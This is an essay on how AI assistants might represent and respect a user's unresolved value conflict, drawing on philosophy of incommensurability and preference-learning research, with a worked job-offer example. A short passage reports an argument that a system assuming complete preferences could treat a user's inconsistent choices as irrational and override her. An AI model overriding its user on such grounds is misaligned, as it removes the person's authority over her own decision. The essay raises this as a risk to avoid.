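# Decision rules for AI assistants that leave a user's value conflict unresolved

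## What an unresolved value conflict is, and what aggregating it does

A person has an unresolved value conflict when two or more of her values favour different options and she has not settled how much of one she would give up for another. Philosophers call such cases hard choices. Their stock example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who, during the Second World War, had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother, and who found neither course better. Most decision software cannot represent this condition. It takes a score for each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, adds the results and ranks the option with the highest total first. If the person deciding has no weights to give, a designer or a default setting supplies them for her. An AI assistant can do the same in a paragraph of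 advice that contains no numbers. Other decision rules work without supplied weights. They leave more of the decision to the person, but they have drawbacks of their own.

Suppose a user who looks after her ailing father asks an assistant to help her think through a job offer in another city. Two values bear on the choice, care for her father and her career, and these are the criteria for scoring her options. She and the assistant have come up with four options and scored each from 0 to 100 on both criteria. She could turn the job down and stay, move, split her week between the cities, or take the job and commute every day, which would leave her too tired to do the job or care for her father well. The last three columns give each option's total when care has a weight of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and career has the remaining weight.

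| Option | Care | Work | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 90 | 20 | 41 | 55 | 69 |
| Move | 20 | 90 | 69 | 55 | 41 |
| Split week | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Daily commute | 40 | 15 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

### The weighted sum

Aggregation combines the scores on all criteria into a single ranking, usually by a weighting, which is a set of numbers that fixes how much each criterion counts. With two criteria, one number is enough, because if care counts for *w*, work counts for 1 − *w*. Stay then totals 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*), which is 20 + 70*w*, and Move totals 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*), which is 90 − 70*w*. The two are level at *w* = 0.5. At 0.55 Stay leads by 58.5 to 51.5, and at 0.45 Move leads by the same margin. A shift of 0.1 in a number the user never gave therefore reverses the advice, and either way she sees a comfortable seven-point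 lead. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because setting *w* to 0.5 is also a choice of weighting.

The split week scores 45 for every value of *w*, while the better of Stay and Move always scores at least 55. So no weighting of these scores ranks the split week first, even for a user who could live with half of each and would find both extremes hard to bear.

Engineers routinely build this kind of sum into machines. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how a self-driving car selects its path. Its planner combines weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one cost function and takes the path with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible judgement about who should bear how much risk. A car has to do something at every moment, so it is hard to see what else they could do.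 Wang's other case involves a slower decision. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States, where sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access but adds transport time and medical risk. Once someone fixes its parameters, each rule ranks the candidates automatically, so it already implies how many deaths a given gain in fairness is worth. The researchers plotted the outcomes, marked the rules that some other rule beat, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. The job offer is closer to the liver policy than to the car, since the user has days or weeks to decide and is the one who will live with the answer.

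### Permissible weightings and incomplete preferences

A user who hasn't settled a tradeoff can still have views about it. The user would reject advice that treated either her father or her career as a minor consideration. Suppose her current values rule out only weights on care below 0.3 or above 0.7. Every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is then a permissible weighting.

Williams uses nearly the same model in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*. An act has the overall value A*x* + (1 − A)*y*, where *x* and *y* are its values by two different standards. Setting A to 0 or 1 is plainly wrong, and in some range between them no single weight is determinately correct. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022) generalize the idea in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* by using a class of permissible preference orderings, which need not come from weights. The sharp cutoffs at 0.3 and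 0.7 are a simplification, since nobody's values really forbid a weight of 0.29 and allow 0.30.

When the weight is a range instead of a single number, one can still compare options by checking whether one of them wins at every weight in the range. The daily commute loses to all three of the others. Stay and the split week beat it on both criteria. Move is worse than the commute for her father, 20 against 40, but its total is higher at every weight below about 0.79, which includes the whole range. So she clearly prefers Move to the commute even though her criteria conflict. Wang makes the general point that this sort of hardness is a relation between options, not between objectives, so two values can be very different in kind without making every choice between them hard.

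The ranking of the other three pairs depends on the weight given to care. Stay beats Move only when that weight is above 0.5, and beats the split week only when it is above roughly 0.36. Move beats the split week only when it is below roughly 0.64. The user has incomplete preferences over these pairs, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Textbook decision theory rules this out with the Completeness axiom, which says that for any two options, a rational agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Ranking options by weighted totals implicitly assumes Completeness, because two totals are either equal or one is larger.

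### Unknown, indifferent or unresolved

This user might send a hesitant message for one of three reasons. She may have a weight, say 0.6, that she hasn't told the assistant. Staying is then better by her own values, 62 to 48, and the assistant only lacks a piece of information. She may instead be indifferent, with a weight of exactly 0.5 that makes the two options equally good to her, so she would lose nothing by tossing a coin. Or she may not have settled on a weight, in which case there is no number yet for the assistant to find out.

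A user's choice does not show whether they already preferred that option. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who takes apple pie over lemon sorbet when only taste matters. On the standard utility model, an observer may infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty. If her preferences can be incomplete, this inference fails, because she may have taken the pie without thinking it better or equal. Wang lists three histories that would leave the same record of a traveller choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday: the traveller preferred Lisbon from the start, had no preference and picked arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then came to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it.

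An assistant can treat an unresolved user as having a hidden weight and assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose it spreads its belief evenly over the range from 0.3 to 0.7 and recommends the option with the highest expected total. Because the totals are linear in *w*, the expected total equals the total at the average weight, 0.5. Stay and Move tie at 55, so the assistant reports a toss-up. If Stay then improves by two points on care, its expected total rises to 56 and the assistant tells her to stay. This is a reasonable way to guess if the user has a real weight that she hasn't disclosed and the assistant can't ask her. But if she has no such weight, the assistant has used the midpoint of the range she had not ruled out as her weighting.

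Wang uses a thought experiment to show why the two cases differ. In it, ethical experts agree, with complete certainty, that several ways of weighting a set of values are permissible and that none is the correct one. There is no ignorance or disagreement left for a probability to describe, yet some options still cannot be ranked against each other. The case only has to be coherent to make this point, even if real experts might never reach such agreement.

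### The small-improvement test

The usual way to tell an incomplete preference from indifference is the small-improvement test. Suppose a neighbour offers to sit with the father one afternoon a week, which raises Stay from 90, 20 to 92, 20. The improved Stay is better than the old one at every permissible weight. If the old Stay and Move were equally good, the improved Stay would also be better than Move, because anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. The indifferent user therefore stays, by 56 to 55. For the unresolved user, the improved Stay totals 20 + 72*w*, which exceeds Move only when *w* is above 0.493. Move is still ahead over the rest of her range, by 69 to 41.6 at the low end. She still has no preference between Stay and Move, so she was not indifferent before the offer.

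Williams works through a case with narrower limits. Someone can give a box of goods either to an arts charity, where it would do 20 units of good for the arts, or to a homelessness charity, where it would relieve 25 units of suffering. The weight on the arts may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on relieving suffering. At 0.4 the arts charity scores 8 and the homelessness charity 15, and at 0.6 they score 12 and 10. Adding a bonus of 1 to the arts option raises its scores to 9 and 13, so the homelessness charity still wins at 0.4 and the arts charity at 0.6.

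This reasoning predates its current name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version in Duncan Luce in 1958, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz applied it in 1986 to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) illustrates it with desserts. A diner tastes a pie and a sorbet and judges neither tastier. The diner then adds whipped cream to the pie and agrees that this improves it, but still does not judge it tastier than the sorbet.

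Chang also explains how this test can go wrong. An improvement too slight for the diner to notice proves nothing, so one should keep adding cream and cinnamon until she is sure the pie is better. The improvement must also be in something that matters to the choice. A gift voucher for staying would not give the father more care, so if it didn't change the user's judgment, one could conclude little about how care and career compare for her.

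A large enough improvement in Stay's work score would resolve the user's conflict. If her present employer made an offer that raised that score from 20 to above 60, Stay would beat Move at every permissible weight. No improvement in Stay's care score alone would be enough, because at the lowest permissible weight on care, Stay would need a care score above 183, and the scale stops at 100.

The test may not distinguish a user who has no definite weight from one who has a definite weight but does not know it, because both could hesitate before and after the neighbour's offer. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) similarly objects that the argument does not separate options that resist comparison from options where "better" is merely vague.

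### Four accounts of what is going on

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang reserves the word for values that can't be measured in a common unit. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), use it as an umbrella term for all the rival explanations, and warn that the contributors to their volume use it differently.

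On Raz's account, staying and moving are incomparable, so the question of which is better has no answer. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can choose rationally between incomparable options. Chang argues that nobody can, and that a person facing them can only "plump" for one, without reasons to guide her. Amartya Sen's standard, which Andersson and Herlitz set out, is less strict and counts a choice as rational if no available alternative is better. An assistant built on Raz's account should expect that further analysis will not produce a ranking. Under Sen's standard, it could still rule out the commute and honestly tell the user that choosing any of the three remaining options would not be a mistake.

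Chang thinks the options in a hard choice can be compared, by a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. The difference between two options can have a direction, favouring one of them, and a size. When one option is better, the difference has both, and when they are equal, it has neither. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither option. For example, two essays with the same middling grade may be on a par if one is original but badly worked out and the other is solid but derivative. If staying and moving are on a par, the user's existing reasons don't settle the choice, and it is up to her to commit to one of them. Goodman applies this to machines, arguing that people can commit to one of several rival definitions of fairness and then build it into a system, but that the system cannot make the commitment. On this view, an assistant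 that picks for the user takes over a commitment that was hers to make, even if it has read her reasons correctly.

According to the vagueness account, which John Broome has done most to defend, staying is either better than moving, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Williams defends a version of this account and draws two practical conclusions. The chooser may take either option, in the sense that no neutral critic could condemn her. But her choice limits her later ones, because it makes sense only under some of the weights in the zone. If a later choice makes sense only under the others, none of the weights in the zone would make the whole course of action defensible. An assistant built on this account would need to remember her earlier choices.

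Chang objects that if the matter were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle it arbitrarily, which leaves out what makes hard choices hard. Williams replies that nothing is at stake in one of Chang's test cases, in which someone has to sort a borderline bald man into one of two piles. When the stakes are higher, flipping a coin over an indeterminate question seems just as callous as flipping one over any other hard choice. The reply is fair, though it rests on intuitions that not everyone will share.

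The remaining view is that a right answer exists and the user does not know it. Wang counts this as a minority position, but Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) defend it in *The Case for Comparability*. They argue from how comparative words behave that, of any two things "good" applies to, one is at least as good as the other. Chang answers the appeal to ignorance by saying that people have authority over some comparisons. A patient comparing a week of severe pain with a year of moderate headaches can have the authority to judge which is more painful to her, lack no information, and still find neither less painful nor the two equal. If the right-answer view holds regardless, the unresolved user has a weight she does not know, and the weighted sum has the correct form. But an assistant cannot work out which option is at least as good as the other just from knowing that one of them is, and the existence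 of a correct weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 does not justify using 0.5.

An assistant therefore does not have to take sides to know that it should not present a ranking based on default weights as the user's own. But its next step depends on which side is right. Helping the user look for an answer makes most sense if one already exists, and if Chang is right, the user may have to create one.

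### The scales are already a judgement

All the arithmetic so far depends on the scores in the table. Chang doubts that such scores exist in general. She argues that there is no unit for saying that the intellectual satisfaction of one career is 1.18 times as great as the financial security of another. Even with two versions of the same pie, we can say that the one with cream is better, but not that it is better by 1.43 units of pleasure.

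The result depends on what the person who drew up the table chose to count as 0 and as 100 on each criterion. Suppose the user and the assistant had reserved 100 on care for round-the-clock professional nursing, which halved every care score. Stay would then score 45 on care and 20 on the job, and Move would score 10 and 90. Nothing about her father or the job has changed, but at equal weights Move now wins by 50 to 32.5, and the two options are level only when care counts for two thirds. Her permissible range would also have to shift, to roughly 0.46 to 0.82, to represent the same values. A question such as "how much does care matter to you, from 0 to 1?" therefore has no definite meaning until she knows what the scales measure.

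Chang notes that some comparisons are easy even without a common unit. A lifetime's achievement, for example, contributes more to a good life than a slice of pie does. In the table, Stay beats the daily commute on both criteria. That result holds however anyone stretches the scales, because it depends only on the order of the options on each criterion. The result that Move beats the commute is less robust, because it also depends on the sizes of the scores and the range of weights.

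### What declining to aggregate requires

An assistant declines to aggregate when no step between the user's scores and its reply depends on a rate of exchange between care and work that she has not set. Leaving out the weighted sum is not enough. The assistant also breaks this condition if it averages over guesses at her weight, lists the option it favours first, or describes one option more warmly than the rest. It can still drop the daily commute, because that option loses at every weight her values permit.

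An assistant can still help a user whose value conflict is unresolved. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argued that people often have to act before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act then only has to be "admissible", not the best. Four rules are meant to put this idea into practice. The assistant can show the user the options that no other option beats. It can satisfice, keeping the options that score well enough on every criterion. It can ask her a question. Or it can defer, by waiting, handing the choice back to her, or taking a step that keeps the options open. Each rule can reintroduce a weighting, through the scales, the height of a threshold, the wording of a question, or what happens while she waits.

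## How a system can detect that a conflict is unresolved

An assistant cannot use any of the four rules until it recognises that the user's conflict is unresolved. If it reads every hesitation as missing information, it will keep estimating the weight she puts on care until the estimate looks good enough to act on, and it will never apply a rule meant for people who have no such weight. It can also make the opposite mistake and treat a user as torn when her weight really is 0.6. It then won't tell her that staying fits her values better, which she would be glad to hear.

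A hesitant message might come from a user who hasn't resolved the conflict, one who is indifferent between the values, or one who has decided how much each value matters but hasn't said so. The assistant has to tell the first apart from the other two.

### Why scores, choices and entropy are not enough

Wang calls detecting an unresolved conflict the identification problem and argues that current AI agents cannot solve it because they are optimisers. An optimiser with one reward function ranks the options by a single total, so none of its outputs can represent an incomplete preference. Listing the options that no other option beats does not help, because easy choices can appear on that list alongside hard ones.

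Records of past choices have the same gap, as the traveller's choice of Lisbon over Barcelona showed. Asking her again on another day would show whether her answers vary, but an indifferent or careless person's answers also vary.

A third candidate is entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads probability over its possible outputs. An agent that gives Stay and Move 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options, while a 90% and 10% split has about 0.47 bits. High entropy can come from a hard choice, but Wang points out that uncertainty and equality also produce it. An assistant will split its probability evenly between Stay and Move if it thinks the user's weight is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, or if it knows that her weight is exactly 0.5. Entropy can also be low when the conflict is unresolved. For example, a model trained on the choices of many people with sick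 parents might put 90% on Stay for a user who has settled nothing.

Language models complicate the argument because they can write that a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model that writes this is predicting text, not weighing anything it cares about. He grants that developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find incommensurable. He expects this to fail in practice because behavioural data rarely separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, and few people know the concept well enough to label examples. A small panel of experts could label them but would not represent the population.

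The first part of this reply matters less for an assistant than for a machine that decides on its own. An assistant only has to notice that the user finds the job offer hard, whether or not it finds the offer hard itself. Wang is mainly concerned with systems that decide on someone's behalf, which is why his central cases are self-driving cars and liver allocation. The second part still applies to an assistant, because even a perfect prediction of what most people find hard would only be a starting estimate for this user.

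### Several reward models instead of one

Wang also sketches a remedy. It builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of permissible preference orderings, which they compare to a jury whose members rank the options differently. The designer gives the agent several reward models. Each is a weighted sum with precise weights, which vary slightly between models within the permissible range. Most systems that combine models take a vote or an average, but this one requires unanimity. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent has a preference. If every model scores the options as equal, it is indifferent. If their results differ, the choice is hard.

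In the job offer example, five models give care weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The first two rank Move above Stay, by 69 to 41 and 62 to 48. The third scores both at 55, and the last two rank Stay above Move by the same margins. Because the rankings differ, the system reports a hard choice. The neighbour's offer of help breaks the tie, so three models now rank Stay higher, but two still rank Move higher. The system therefore still reports a hard choice, as it should after such a small improvement. Every model ranks the daily commute below the other three options, so the system has a clear preference against it.

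With two criteria, the designer could use just two models. The gap between two options' totals changes linearly with the weight on care, so if Stay leads at both 0.3 and 0.7, it leads at every weight between them. The spread of the weights matters more than the number of models. Three models with weights of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 would all rank Stay first, and the system would miss the conflict.

Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal, did not test whether it is technically feasible, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. The job example shows two further limits, the first of which concerns indifference. Two options can tie at every weight in a range only if their scores are identical on both criteria. If a user's settled weight is 0.5 and she is therefore indifferent between two very different lives, the ensemble would still classify her choice as hard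 unless every model had her exact weight.

The other, more serious limit is that the models' outputs would differ in the same way if the five weights were an assistant's guesses at a number the user has but hasn't disclosed. Wang recognises that the ensemble is close to robust optimisation, a family of methods that look for decisions that hold up across a range of possible weights. He distinguishes the two by their assumptions, since robust optimisation assumes that a correct weighting exists but is unknown, while the ensemble assumes that there is none. This is a real difference in what the weights represent, but it doesn't appear in the output, so the designer has to know already that the range describes the user's values and not the system's ignorance of them. The ensemble is therefore a good way to represent an unresolved conflict once someone has established the range, but a poor way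 to detect one.

### Total and net evidence

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the reasons for each option separate instead of letting them cancel. For each criterion, they multiply the difference between the two options' scores, *d*, by the criterion's weight, *ω*. The total evidence, *r* = Σ *ω*|*d*|, is the sum of the sizes of these products, ignoring their signs. The net evidence, *κ* = Σ *ωd*, is the sum with signs included.

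Two thresholds then sort each comparison. If *r* is below the first threshold, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If *r* is high enough but the absolute value of *κ* is smaller than a set fraction of *r*, strong reasons on both sides nearly balance and the person is in conflict. Otherwise, the person has a preference. Flanigan and Si illustrate the two undecided states with a runaway trolley. Choosing whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich is a matter of indifference, while choosing whether it hits someone's mother or a thousand strangers is a conflict.

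In the job offer example, scores run from 0 to 1, and care and work each have a weight of 0.5. Stay scores 0.7 higher than Move on care and 0.7 lower on work, so the total evidence is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 and the net evidence is 0.35 − 0.35 = 0. If she is choosing between two flats in the new city, and one is 0.02 better for visits from her father and 0.02 worse for the office, the net evidence is also 0, but the total is only 0.02. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for learning preferences from comparisons, uses only the difference between two options' overall scores, which corresponds to the net evidence, *κ*. It therefore treats the flats and the job offer alike. Flanigan and Si prove that models of this type are the special case of theirs in which both thresholds are zero and no value depends on what happens in other decisions.

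The table shows the results of both methods for all six pairs, using a weight of 0.5 and thresholds of 0.25 for Flanigan and Si, and the five weights above for Wang.

| Pair | Total *r* | Net *κ* | Flanigan and Si | Wang's ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay and Move | 0.70 | 0 | Conflict | Hard choice |
| Stay and Split week | 0.35 | 0.10 | Prefers Stay | Hard choice |
| Move and Split week | 0.35 | 0.10 | Prefers Move | Hard choice |
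| Move and Daily commute | 0.475 | 0.275 | Prefers Move | Prefers Move |
| Stay and Daily commute | 0.275 | 0.275 | Prefers Stay | Prefers Stay |
| Split week and Daily commute | 0.175 | 0.175 | Indifferent | Prefers Split week |

The measures disagree on half the pairs. The clearest error is in the last row, where the split week is better than the commute on both criteria and a sensible user would prefer it. The model classifies the pair as indifferent because the advantage is below the threshold. An assistant using these measures should first check whether one option is at least as good on every criterion.

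The rows with the split week show a deeper difference. The ensemble reports a hard choice when one of its five models dissents. Flanigan and Si start from one weight, and at 0.5 the reasons for Stay outweigh those for the split week by just enough to count as a preference. Using a single weight can also lead the model to report conflict when the user's tradeoff is settled. For Stay and Move, *κ* divided by *r* is 2*w* − 1, so with a threshold of 0.25 the model reports conflict for any weight between 0.375 and 0.625, including the user's settled weight of 0.6. She may well find the decision painful, and "conflict" is a fair word for that, but she has already settled how to weigh her values.

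### What forced answers do

Most preference surveys offer two options and require a choice. Whether this does harm depends on how undecided people choose. If they pick at random, their answers only add noise.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested whether undecided people choose at random when forced to answer. They asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependants. On 15 such questions, 60 participants had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, about 30%. If undecided people in the forced group had chosen at random, splitting those 275 answers equally between the patients should reproduce that group's results. The equal split gives the more popular patients about 77% of the vote, but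 the forced group gave them 83%. Dropping the coin answers, which assumes that undecided people would choose in the same proportions as everyone else, gives 89%, which does not match either. The researchers rejected both explanations.

In one of their cases, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin instead did so. This suggests that forced answers make one extra drink look like a weighty reason, although most people would not let it decide the matter if they had another option. An assistant that asks "care or career?" and accepts only those answers could record an equally slight consideration as the user's priority.

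Flanigan and Si simulated how such answers affect a system that learns from them. Each decision had five candidates for a scarce good, each described by five features, and the system had to learn how much weight a person gave each feature. The researchers drew 40 sets of true weights, let the system choose its own questions, and set both thresholds at 0.25. The system assumed that everyone always had a preference. When the simulated person was undecided, she chose in one of three ways: by tossing a coin, by following the most important feature that gave her a clear answer, or by picking the candidate most like herself.

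The learned weights were wrong by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. People who fell back on their most important feature ended up with too much weight on it in 38 of 40 runs, and people who favoured candidates like themselves had weights skewed towards their own features in 35 of 40. The effect on decisions was much smaller on average. Flanigan and Si measured the value lost, by the person's true weights, as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates:

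| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

For an assistant that makes thousands of minor choices, an average loss of this size may be acceptable in exchange for simpler questions. The worst-case figures come from a search over every possible set of candidates, so they show how bad one decision could be, not how often such decisions occur.

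Both columns also understate the harm to later decisions. If the user's weight is 0.5, Stay and Move have equal totals, so this measure counts no loss whichever she picks. But harm occurs when the system later applies weights it learned from an answer she never endorsed. For example, she might say "stay" on the evening after a bad visit to her father, and the assistant might then steer her away from a promotion the following year.

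Forced answers can also make a person look unreliable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare may pick at random, and so reverse herself when the same options come up again. A system that assumes complete preferences would treat this reversal as irrational. In the standard model of an AI assistant that can either act or defer to a human, a system has less reason to defer to her if it is confident of what she wants and regards her as irrational, so her inability to rank two options would become a reason to override her.

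### Letting people say they are undecided

The obvious fix is to let people answer that they are undecided. Flanigan and Si found that in their simulations this also made learning faster, often by a wide margin. They compared learners that forced a choice, learners that discarded undecided answers, and learners that used them. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used undecided answers brought its error below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, against 0.16 for forced choices and 0.34 for discarded answers. The forced-choice learner had an advantage it would lack in a real survey, because the simulated people's answers matched its assumptions exactly. It did better than the others only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

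In the job offer example, an undecided answer narrows down the user's weight more than a forced choice does. Suppose the threshold for conflict is 0.25 and she answers without error. If she says she is undecided between Stay and Move, her weight lies between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the full range. If she has to choose and says "stay", the system learns only that her weight is at least 0.5, which leaves half the range. The system doesn't have to know her thresholds in advance. Flanigan and Si found that a learner that estimated them along with the weights was almost as fast.

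All these gains are in finding a person's true weighting, and the simulations assume that everyone has one. Their learner ends by reporting the average of the weights that remain plausible. If belief is spread evenly after the undecided answer above, that average is 0.5, the same midpoint that an assistant reaches by guessing at a hidden weight. If the user has no such weight, improving the method only makes the estimate of a nonexistent weight more precise.

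Flanigan and Si do not claim that the option with the highest weighted total is the one the person most prefers. They also describe another way to use the same answers, which applies the thresholds to whole decision rules as well as to single questions. The result would then show where the person is in conflict instead of hiding it. This second use is more promising for an assistant because the recommendation can preserve the indecision a person reports, but their simulations do not measure how well it works.

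### Signs of indecision in what people write

Users in conversation rarely have a set way to mark themselves as undecided, so an assistant has to infer it from their words. Flanigan and Si give some evidence that people's words can show this. They analysed 20 transcripts from an interview study, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues' *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which each participant talked through three choices between kidney patients. They looked for five signs: open statements of difficulty, self-correction, weighing back and forth, long hedging, and discomfort at having to choose. Researchers coded the transcripts by hand, and a language model coded them separately. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices. One participant, asked to choose between a patient who had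 a dependant and would live ten more years and a patient who had none and would live twenty, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

These figures do not show how common conflict is in everyday requests, because Keswani and colleagues built each participant's first comparison so that two features the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "probably" also fit a person who lacks information as well as one who is torn, and some people hedge about everything. The transcripts support only the conclusion that people given a deliberately constructed conflict often talk in ways that an attentive reader, human or machine, can pick up.

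*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examines whether language models can be indecisive themselves, which is a separate question from whether they read a user's ambivalence correctly. Its prompts present two patients and let the model choose either one or flip a coin. Another version replaces the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". A model that picks the coin has given an undecided answer, but this doesn't show that it would notice indecision in a user's message. A test of that skill would need users whose state the experimenters already knew. For example, an assistant could receive the same hesitant message from someone who has settled how to weigh the values, someone who is indifferent, and someone who is still unresolved. The experimenters could then let it continue each conversation and see whether its conclusions differed.

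### False alarms and missed conflicts

A fairly accurate detector can still be wrong most of the time when it reports a conflict. Suppose one request in ten involves an unresolved conflict, and an assistant detects nine out of ten of these but also flags two out of ten ordinary requests. Out of 100 requests, it will flag about 9 correctly and about 18 wrongly, so two thirds of the users it treats as torn only wanted an answer. Wang makes a related point about speed, arguing that a self-driving car would be dangerous and defeat its own purpose if it handed every hard choice to the driver. A few false alarms are acceptable when a user is choosing where to live, but they soon become tiresome in minor choices, such as picking a sandwich.

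People can also overuse the undecided answer. Flanigan and Si assume that reports of indecision are accurate apart from some noise, but they acknowledge that real people may say "undecided" to save effort. People also vary widely in how often they choose an undecided option. In a second study by McElfresh and colleagues, 132 participants each answered 40 kidney questions with the coin available, and 26 never used it.

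Those who did choose the coin had no single reason. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to each person's answers. For 29 of the remaining 106 participants, the best fit was that they were undecided when the patients seemed nearly equal. For another 22, it was that they were undecided when both patients seemed like good choices. No one's answers best fitted the rule that a person is undecided unless one patient is clearly better on every feature, so an assistant should not assume that a user is stuck just because her options involve a tradeoff. The researchers also suggest that some participants chose the coin because it seemed fair, or to escape responsibility for a stranger's death. Neither motive applies straightforwardly to someone deciding about her own career.

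Missed conflicts are harder to notice, because the assistant sees nothing unusual. Flanigan and Si identify one source that better questions about single choices cannot remove, which is that some values concern a whole pattern of decisions. The user might want to share her father's care fairly with her brother over the years, and whether staying this time is fair depends on what each of them does at other times. Flanigan and Si prove that comparing one choice at a time cannot reveal such a value when it favours each side equally often across everything else that might happen. In their example, a person cares almost entirely about equal shares and slightly about favouring family, but the system detects only the second value and gives everything to the relative. An assistant that only compares Stay with Move could likewise miss the user's concern about her brother and mistake a serious conflict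 for a settled preference.

Wang doubts that ordinary people could reliably use a separate answer for "incommensurable". In the simulations by Flanigan and Si, separating conflict from indifference barely improved the learning of weights, so a survey could use a single undecided answer. An assistant still needs the distinction, because suggesting a coin toss would suit an indifferent user but might insult one whose conflict is unresolved. The small-improvement test separates the two without technical vocabulary, since the assistant only has to ask whether the neighbour's offer would settle the decision.

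A simple way to avoid diagnosing conflict too often is to ask the user to choose between staying and the daily commute. The commute is worse on both criteria, so a user who understands the options should easily reject it. If she says she is undecided about that pair too, she may be tired, or the scores may have left out something she cares about, and the assistant has little reason yet to read her indecision about Stay and Move as a conflict between care and career.

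## Showing the options that no other option beats

An assistant can shorten a list of options without weighting the criteria. It scores each option on every criterion, removes any option that another one dominates, and shows the user the rest. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is called Pareto-admissible.

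In the job example, Stay and the split week both dominate the daily commute. In every other pair, each option is better on one criterion, so the assistant shows the user Stay, Move and the split week. It doesn't need to ask how much she cares about her career, and stretching a criterion's scale would not change the list.

The assistant should still tell her that it removed the commute, and why. *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery*, a paper on a form of focused radiation treatment, says the only good reason to accept a dominated plan is that the scores leave out something that matters. If the commute still appeals to her, the table may be missing a criterion.

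### Maximality and E-admissibility

Once the user has ruled out some weights, the assistant can apply a stricter filter, though philosophers disagree about how strict it should be. Under maximality, a standard associated with Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, an option stays unless one other option beats it at every remaining weight. Under Isaac Levi's standard, E-admissibility, an option stays only if it ranks first at at least one remaining weight.

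The split week is maximal because neither Stay nor Move beats it at every weight in her range. It beats Stay by 45 to 41 when care has a weight of 0.3, and it beats Move by the same score when the weight is 0.7. But either Stay or Move always scores at least 55, so the split week never comes first, and Levi would remove it for that reason.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, makes the general argument with an example of two leaders who must agree on what to do about a war. George prefers staying the course to withdrawing in phases, and withdrawing in phases to cutting and running. Tony ranks the three in the opposite order. They agree about how good each outcome would be and disagree about the probabilities, but the algebra is the same when the disagreement is about values. Each scores his favourite option 1 and his least favourite 0. George scores phased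 withdrawal *x*, and Tony scores it *y*.

Suppose a joint view gives George's assessment a weight of α and Tony's a weight of 1 − α. Staying the course then scores α, cutting and running scores 1 − α, and phased withdrawal scores α*x* + (1 − α)*y*. One of the two extremes always scores at least 0.5, so if *x* and *y* are both below 0.5, phased withdrawal never scores highest. Levi calls such an option second worst and concludes that the leaders may choose either extreme but not the compromise.

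The user's two most extreme permissible weights can stand in for George and Tony. At 0.7, Stay totals 69, the split week 45 and Move 41, which puts the split week a seventh of the way from the worst total to the best. At 0.3, Stay and Move swap totals and the split week stays a seventh of the way up, so it is second worst. If it had scored 60 on both criteria, it would be about two thirds of the way up at both weights. It would also come first at every weight between roughly 0.43 and 0.57, so Levi's standard would keep it.

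Levi treats second-worst status as the exact test for exclusion. The test is exact when both sides give the compromise the same score, but it can miss a compromise that they score very differently. If George gives phased withdrawal 0.9 and Tony gives it 0.05, George does not consider it second worst. Yet at α = 0.5 it scores 0.475 against 0.5 for each extreme, and it also loses at every other share. When every share from 0 to 1 is allowed, a compromise comes first at some share only if its scores *x* and *y* add up to at least 1.

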